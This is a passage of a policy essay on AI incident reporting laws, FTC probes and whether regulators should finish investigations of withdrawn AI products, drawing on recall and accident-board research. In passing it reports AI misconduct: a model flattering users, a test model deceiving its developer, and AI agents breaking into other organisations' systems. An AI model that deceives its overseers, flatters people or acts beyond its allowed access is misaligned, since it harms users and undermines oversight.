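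Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The company said the activity had stopped, and published its own report the next day. The report confirmed several incidents, but Curi and colleagues note that it gave no details of the other government agencies involved.

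### What companies have to report

Prosecutors were able to charge Cruise over a false report because a federal order required the company to report serious crashes. Until 2026, no comparable American rule covered a chatbot that flatters people or praises Hitler. California and New York have since passed laws on the most powerful models, and the EU has a code of practice for them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be closer to the Californian law but gives companies less time to report.

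The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the AI Office has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet it. Companies that don't sign the code, such as Meta, have to show in some other way that they comply.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it | What the public gets |
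|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or dangerous deception of the developer outside a test | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |
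| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of incident reports |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving the company's models | "Immediately" | The White House's AI task force | Whatever the company discloses |

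The EU's code has the most useful reporting requirements. Companies must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. They send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They keep the records for at least five years. California asks for little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

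California also sets a high threshold. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o and Grok's posts would almost certainly not have qualified. The EU's code covers serious harm to a single person's mental health, so OpenAI might have had to report GPT-4o's flattery if it had known that the flattery contributed to a breakdown. Otherwise, the code would not have required a report either.

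A different gap applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. California's law covers a model deceiving its developer only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. That exclusion makes sense, because companies might run fewer tests if each bad result could lead to a report. But it also means OpenAI probably didn't have to report the tests that led it to shelve the model. The largest developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI may have mentioned GPT-6.1 Astra in one of these summaries, but the public can't read them.

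The public would learn little about even a qualifying incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and developers can't learn from an anonymised yearly summary which model failed or how. Confidentiality probably makes companies franker, as it does when they report near misses in aviation. But aviation authorities also publish detailed investigations of individual accidents, which these AI rules don't guarantee. Unlike Article 73(6), the rules also don't restrict altering a system before the authorities know about the change.

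On 9 October, after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that reporting incidents was "not optional" but named no penalty for companies that fail to report them. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of the task force's leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

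### The FTC's demands

The FTC can demand the records that companies leave out of their post-mortems. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. According to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), an official described an industry-wide investigation of dangers to consumers and said that the hack of Hugging Face had made it more urgent.

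On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC could accuse a company of deceiving consumers if the company advertised its models as safe while its own tests showed otherwise. The FTC could bring that case without proving exactly why a model misbehaved.

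A case about a model that no consumer has used would be harder to bring. The FTC could argue that a developer acted unfairly by letting a test model loose on other people's websites, if consumers suffered substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers who instruct agents in security tests should be liable if the tests end in hacks. He voted against the Rytr case, but the two positions are compatible because the developers in the tests were running the agents themselves.

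On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but named none. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day, and had warned in its filing for the sale that the government would probably continue to give it disproportionate scrutiny. Anthropic has an obvious interest in presenting the inquiry as disproportionate. But Ferguson also helps to lead the White House task force, which oversees a voluntary accord with AI companies, so readers may reasonably wonder how independently the FTC chooses its targets. Findings that include the evidence would help to address that doubt, whichever company they concern.

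The FTC's inquiry may not produce any public findings. Agencies use civil investigative demands to prepare for possible lawsuits, and the FTC generally keeps the documents confidential unless it brings a case. It could also settle, or close the inquiry without findings. The demands of 26 October are the latest step made public, and the FTC has not announced a complaint or findings.

The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organisations, including METR, a research group that tests AI models. An outside tester's records could be especially valuable because they would let the FTC compare a company's account with results the company didn't write.

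## What finishing gains, what it costs, and how it can be done

A regulator that keeps investigating a withdrawn AI product uses its staff on a harm that has mostly stopped. The effort is worthwhile if companies learn from the findings and the prospect of findings doesn't make other companies slower to withdraw theirs. There is hardly any evidence from AI on either point, but researchers have studied both in older industries.

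### What carmakers learned from recalls

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, examined all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. They asked whether a company learns more from a recall it starts itself or from one the authorities push it into. Engineers may look harder for the cause of a problem when they have chosen to fix it, and an outside order may only make them defensive. But a company may be too set in its ways to change unless forced.

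A study of carmakers measured learning by the decline in a company's later involuntary recalls. Voluntary recalls led to a larger decline than mandated ones, at least partly because companies learned less deeply from the mandated ones. This weakens the case for using compulsion to make companies learn. If AI companies behave like carmakers, pressure from a regulator could lead to a more superficial internal review than the engineers would have done on their own.

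However, the result has limited bearing on withdrawals under investigation. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, count a recall as involuntary once NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has opened an investigation. By that definition, Google withdrew its map tool voluntarily, but Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 was involuntary because NHTSA had been investigating for two years. The car research therefore supports encouraging companies to act before a regulator opens an investigation, but it doesn't show that a company learns more if the regulator closes an open case after a withdrawal.

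There are other possible explanations. Carmakers that wait for NHTSA may be worse at quality control. And a company can reduce its involuntary recalls either by building better cars or by recalling bad ones before NHTSA notices.

In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert used 459 yearly observations of 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011. They found that increases in the size of a company's recalls led to fewer injuries and recalls later, partly because its cars became more reliable. Reliability improved less at brands with a good reputation for quality. It improved most at companies whose car models shared parts and factories, presumably because a lesson from one model applied to the others. AI companies often build many products on one AI model, so they might benefit in the same way.

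*Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* (2017) describes the evidence on repeat recalls as mixed, with some studies linking past recalls to fewer future ones and some to more. It cites Haunschild and Rhee for both results.

All these studies measure what the recalling company learned, but the main argument for publishing findings is that other companies can learn from them. A case from the toy industry is more relevant to that argument. Toy companies used to assume that a small part would pass harmlessly through a child who swallowed it, but two or more magnets can rupture the intestines. According to Bapuji, Crossan and Hora, in *Is Recalling Good?*, doctors knew this by 1996, but the toy industry didn't find out until the first magnet recall in March 2006. Other AI companies could likewise miss findings about a product if a regulator publishes them only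 on its own website, in legal language.

Bapuji and colleagues also describe a cradle that Graco made in 1989 without a restraint belt, although its engineers had recommended one. After several babies died, Graco recalled all 169,000 cradles it had sold. A rival that reads about the recall learns to add a belt. If it also learns that managers overruled the engineers, it can check whether its own managers do the same.

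### Whether anyone follows accident reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, can only make recommendations. By its own count, governments and the transport industry carried out almost 82% of the more than 12,100 recommendations it made in roughly its first four decades. The yearly rates in its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) hardly change, from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.2% in 2008, probably because each one includes all earlier recommendations.

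That is a high rate for an agency that can't fine anyone. But it measures whether the recipients acted, not whether accidents became rarer, and the NTSB also accepts alternatives to what it asked for. Progress can be slow. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB* reports that after about a year, the board had closed eight of the recommendations on its 2021–2022 "Most Wanted" list, none of them in aviation, and some 167 were still open. The board considered the response unacceptable for seven of the 19 open aviation recommendations.

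Private companies can ignore the NTSB's recommendations altogether. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention. The board's chairman said in 2020 that the other five had replied but Tesla had not. Tesla issued a recall to strengthen Autopilot's warnings more than six years after the recommendation, and only after an investigation by NHTSA, which, unlike the NTSB, can order recalls.

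### What AI incident databases leave out

The AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections of AI failures, was explicitly modeled on aviation, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). But its editors work mostly from news and trade media, while an aviation investigator starts with the wreckage and the flight recorder.

Even counting incidents this way is difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the database accepts "alleged" harms and near harms, and some entries describe a general pattern or a possible weakness. The OECD's monitor groups articles about an incident within a four-day window, so it may count the incident again when a newspaper returns to the story months later. The paper still treats such totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents never become public.

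Causes are even harder to establish. Ezell and colleagues describe a way to classify incidents by technical cause using public information, but point out that identifying more precise causes requires information that isn't public. For example, a model may be biased because of the instructions given to the people who rated its answers during training, and a journalist will rarely see those instructions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and warns that collecting reports doesn't in itself enable learning. One approach it describes uses language models to infer possible causes from the reports.

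A cause that a language model infers from a newspaper article is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test against the company's records. There appears to be no published count of how many entries in these databases record an established root cause. Probably only a small minority do, given how the editors collect them.

### One finished review and one abandoned

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created under President Biden, was meant to investigate computer security failures the way the NTSB investigates accidents. Its members were government officials and private experts, but it couldn't compel anyone to testify. Its 2024 report on Microsoft shows how much a finished review can still add to a company's own explanation.

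In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). That September, Microsoft published an explanation saying the hackers had probably taken the digital key they used from a file its systems saved after a crash. By November, Microsoft had admitted to the board that this was inaccurate, because it had no evidence that the file had contained the key. It corrected the published explanation only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

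The board never established how the hackers got the key, but it concluded that the intrusion was "preventable" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul" (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). The public therefore learned that the company's post-mortem was wrong and that the fault went beyond one lost key.

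It is harder to say how much Microsoft changed because of the report. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credits the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to improve, including the Secure Future Initiative. But Microsoft announced that programme in November 2023, several months before the report came out. The board's review was already under way by then, so its questions may have contributed.

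The board's next subject was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. In January 2025 the Trump administration disbanded the board, which derailed the investigation, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security*. That May, senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to re-establish it, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). Security agencies have published technical advice about the hackers' methods, but the board never reported which decisions at the telephone companies had let them in, so smaller carriers have no equivalent of the Microsoft report to help them avoid the same mistakes.

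DHS had seen the risk of leaving the Cyber Safety Review Board without a law establishing it. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which DHS proposed, would have required the board to issue a report with findings after each review and allowed it to start a review on its own by a two-thirds vote. Congress didn't pass the bill.

### When continuing makes companies slower to withdraw

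One objection to finishing these investigations is that a company may keep selling its product if withdrawing it won't end the investigation. An invented example shows when this objection is right.

A regulator is investigating an image generator. If the company withdraws it, the company loses *R* = $4 million in profit. If it keeps the product on sale, the harm continues and it expects to pay *H* = $3 million in additional fines and damages. Findings about what has already happened would cost it *E* = $5 million in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator finishes the investigation after a withdrawal, and *q* the chance that it finishes if the product stays on sale. The company withdraws if that is cheaper:

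*R* + *pE* < *H* + *qE*, or *H* > *R* + (*p* − *q*)*E*

The findings affect the decision only if withdrawing changes the chance that the regulator will publish them. If the regulator always finishes its investigations, *p* equals *q*, and the company compares only *H* with *R*.

The table assumes that the regulator is certain to finish the investigation if the product stays on sale. The last column shows how much proper testing before launch would be worth to the company if it cut the chance of this fault from 50% to 10%. This value is 40% of whichever cost the company would choose to bear.

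| What the regulator does after a withdrawal | Cost of keeping the product | Cost of withdrawing it | The company's choice | Value of testing before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the case | $8 million | $4 million | Withdraws | $1.6 million |
| Always finishes | $8 million | $9 million | Keeps it | $3.2 million |
| Always finishes, but takes $1.5 million off the fine | $8 million | $7.5 million | Withdraws | $3 million |
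| Finishes one case in four | $8 million | $5.25 million | Withdraws | $2.1 million |

The objection is right about this company if the regulator always finishes and offers no discount on the fine, because the company then keeps its product on sale. A promise to close the case would get the company to withdraw the product, but it would also discourage testing. If proper testing costs $2 million, the company skips it only when it knows that a withdrawal will end the investigation. A regulator that always closes the case after a withdrawal would get faster withdrawals and more faulty launches. With a modest discount on the fine, the company still tests the product properly and withdraws it if it is faulty, and the regulator still gets its findings.

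Many companies would also withdraw the product without the promise. If the additional fines and damages came to $6 million, the company would withdraw it even if the regulator always finished its investigations, since $9 million is less than $11 million.

The threat of an investigation discourages withdrawal more when only the company's own engineers know about the fault. Suppose the chance of a completed investigation is 10% if the company keeps quiet and 80% if it withdraws the product, because a sudden withdrawal attracts attention. Even with *H* at $6 million, keeping the product costs 6 + 0.1 × 5 = $6.5 million and withdrawing it costs 4 + 0.8 × 5 = $8 million, so the company keeps quiet. It would need a discount of about $2 million to withdraw.

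Google, Meta and xAI withdrew or restricted their image tools after outsiders had found the problem, so they couldn't have kept it secret. Finishing the investigation in such cases probably wouldn't discourage many withdrawals. A regulator should be more careful when a company finds a fault itself, because that company could choose to hide it.

The example leaves out harm that the company never pays for, which may be most of the harm. It also assumes that the fines are large enough to matter, but a company much larger than Scatter Lab could treat a penalty like the one over the Iruda chatbot as a minor expense. Publicity may matter more than any fine. Carmakers delay recalls to limit the damage to their share price and avoid being the first in the news, according to *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021). After one company announces a recall, its competitors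 follow in clusters. A regulator can't remove the fear of bad publicity by closing cases.

### What American polluters did

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies for reporting their own violations. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Violations that inspectors have already found do not qualify.

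In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested what makes companies come forward. Factories and other sites were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. This fits the example above, because an inspection raises *q*, the chance that the truth comes out anyway, and immunity reduces the penalty for confessing. If regulators had frightened companies into silence, recent enforcement should have led to fewer confessions.

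In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported themselves and committed to checking their own operations improved their compliance and environmental performance. These companies also benefited from fewer inspections afterwards. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the violations companies reported tended to be more minor than those the EPA discovered itself, and often involved paperwork. An AI company might likewise report a missing document promptly and keep quiet about an image generator that produces abuse material.

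These studies make it doubtful that regulators have to drop cases to get cooperation. They can't show how large a discount an AI regulator should offer, because correcting a violation is different from giving up a profitable product.

### Staff and trade secrets

The strongest argument for stopping is that regulators have too few staff. In Australia, the people who spent years investigating Kmart's disused cameras could have investigated cameras still in use.

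Closing a case can also create work later, as it did when the European Commission had to return to TikTok's addictive design. But many findings won't save a regulator time, and it can't know in advance which ones will.

Finishing a random selection of cases would reduce the burden. The US tax authority audits some returns at random, partly to learn what people get wrong, and no taxpayer can be sure of avoiding an audit. In the invented example, finishing one case in four was enough to make testing worthwhile. But random selection might include a trivial case and miss an important one, so a regulator would probably also want to choose some cases itself.

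Companies also object that findings reveal trade secrets. Much of what was useful in the finished cases would not have helped a competitor copy the product. Uber's rivals gained no advantage from learning that its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, and xAI lost no valuable technique when Canada's privacy commissioner explained that the company had not considered mass abuse. Regulators can black out details that would help a competitor, although in Kmart's case they removed the figures another retailer would have needed to judge whether the system worked.

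A better reason for secrecy is that findings can help people misuse other products. If one image generator accepts a certain kind of indirect wording, others may accept it too. Security researchers deal with this by telling the affected companies first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. A regulator could do the same, as long as the company can't extend the period indefinitely.

### A smaller fine but the same finding

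In European cartel cases, the first company to confess can escape the fine entirely, but the Commission's public decision still names it and describes what it did. MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016 by revealing its price-fixing cartel with Europe's other largest truck makers. Similarly, under EU data protection law, an authority may find a breach but impose no sanction if the company dealt with it promptly.

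The same approach would suit AI products. A regulator could publish in advance how much it will reduce a fine if a company withdraws its product early, and grant the reduction only if the company keeps the old model, the filters and the logs.

However, a regulator controls only its own fine. Haulage companies sued the truck makers, including MAN, for damages, relying on the Commission's decision. Applications for leniency fell in the years around 2020, and many competition lawyers blamed such lawsuits. If the lawsuits that follow a finding cost more than the fine, even a full discount may not persuade a company to withdraw.

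### Reports that victims can't use in court

US law bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A US Senate bill of the early 1970s would have gone further for road accident investigations by also keeping their reports out of criminal and administrative cases.

The bar on using NTSB reports as evidence covers the board's analysis and its conclusion about the probable cause, but courts often admit the separate factual reports that its investigators write. A company that explains its software to the NTSB is therefore only partly protected. The protection also burdens victims, who may have to pay their own experts to prove what the public can already read in the board's report.

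Two bills in Congress would apply the idea to AI. The first came from Senator Ed Markey in September 2026, after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August. Australia's prime minister said the company told his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox.

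Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Markey wants a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that would work independently of enforcement and assign no legal fault or liability. The board would have five members, no more than three from one party, and its own engineers and forensic experts. Unlike the old Cyber Safety Review Board, it could issue subpoenas. It could also investigate near misses, which companies currently have little reason to publicise.

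In November a bipartisan group proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The board would cover hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would have had no reason to investigate Google's map tool or Grok's images, which harmed people without breaking into anything. The bill, like those on the FTC's powers, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

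Another drawback of separating the investigator from the enforcer is that a board with no power to punish depends on a different agency to act on its findings. Tesla's silence after the 2017 recommendation illustrates this. Such a board works best alongside a regulator with enforcement powers.

### Facts that both sides accept

A regulator and a company can also agree on what happened and leave only the legal consequences to a judge. Australian regulators often do this. In October 2025 a court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach that affected more than 223,000 people. The company had accepted the facts and admitted breaking the privacy law, so the judge could rule without a long trial. In the United States, Cruise agreed to a statement of facts when it settled with federal prosecutors over its false crash report.

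An agreed statement gives the public much more information than a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and it takes less time than a contested case. But the two sides negotiate the text, and readers can't tell what was left out. For example, a company may accept that its filter failed on condition that the statement doesn't mention who had warned about it.

An agreed statement works best when the technical facts are simple or the regulator already has the documents. If a regulator asks for a statement a week after the withdrawal, the company still knows far more than the regulator and can largely write the account of what happened itself.

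### Short reports when a case closes

When a regulator can't justify a full investigation, it could at least publish two or three pages on what it knows, as NHTSA does for car defects. A useful document about an AI product would identify the version, describe the failure and how often it occurred, and state what the company changed and whether anyone outside it had tested the change. It would also list any information the regulator requested but did not receive.

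That list would make it harder for a company to present the closure as proof that nothing was wrong. In the case of The Good Guys, even a rough count of the customers it had scanned would have been useful.

A short report could repeat the company's version because nobody has had time to check it, so the regulator should mark which facts it has verified. Companies would probably insist on commenting before publication, and a dispute over a few sentences could take months. A regulator might then decide that even a two-page report is too much trouble unless the law requires one.

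### Reopening the case on relaunch

Companies can relaunch many of these products, so a regulator could suspend its investigation and resume it automatically if the product returns. Elements of this approach already exist. The consent decree against iTutorGroup, the online teaching company, extends its obligations if the company starts hiring in the United States again. Ofcom has reserved the right to return to the parts of its X investigation that it set aside, and the European Commission can reopen a case if the facts change materially.

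Each of these arrangements depends on somebody at the agency noticing the change and deciding to act. A stronger version would require the company to give notice before relaunching the product and to hand over the test results it would have had to provide if the investigation had continued. This would use almost none of the regulator's resources if the product never returned.

A company would have an incentive to relaunch the product under another name, or to put the same model into a different product. Meta withdrew its tagging tool but kept Muse Image, the model behind it. So the condition would have to describe what the system does, such as generating pictures of real people without their consent, not just name the feature.

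The evidence would also have to last for as long as the investigation could be reopened. The Commission's order to keep records about Grok, for example, expires at the end of the year. If a company under such an order waited until January to restore a withdrawn feature, the investigation could reopen with most of the old logs gone.
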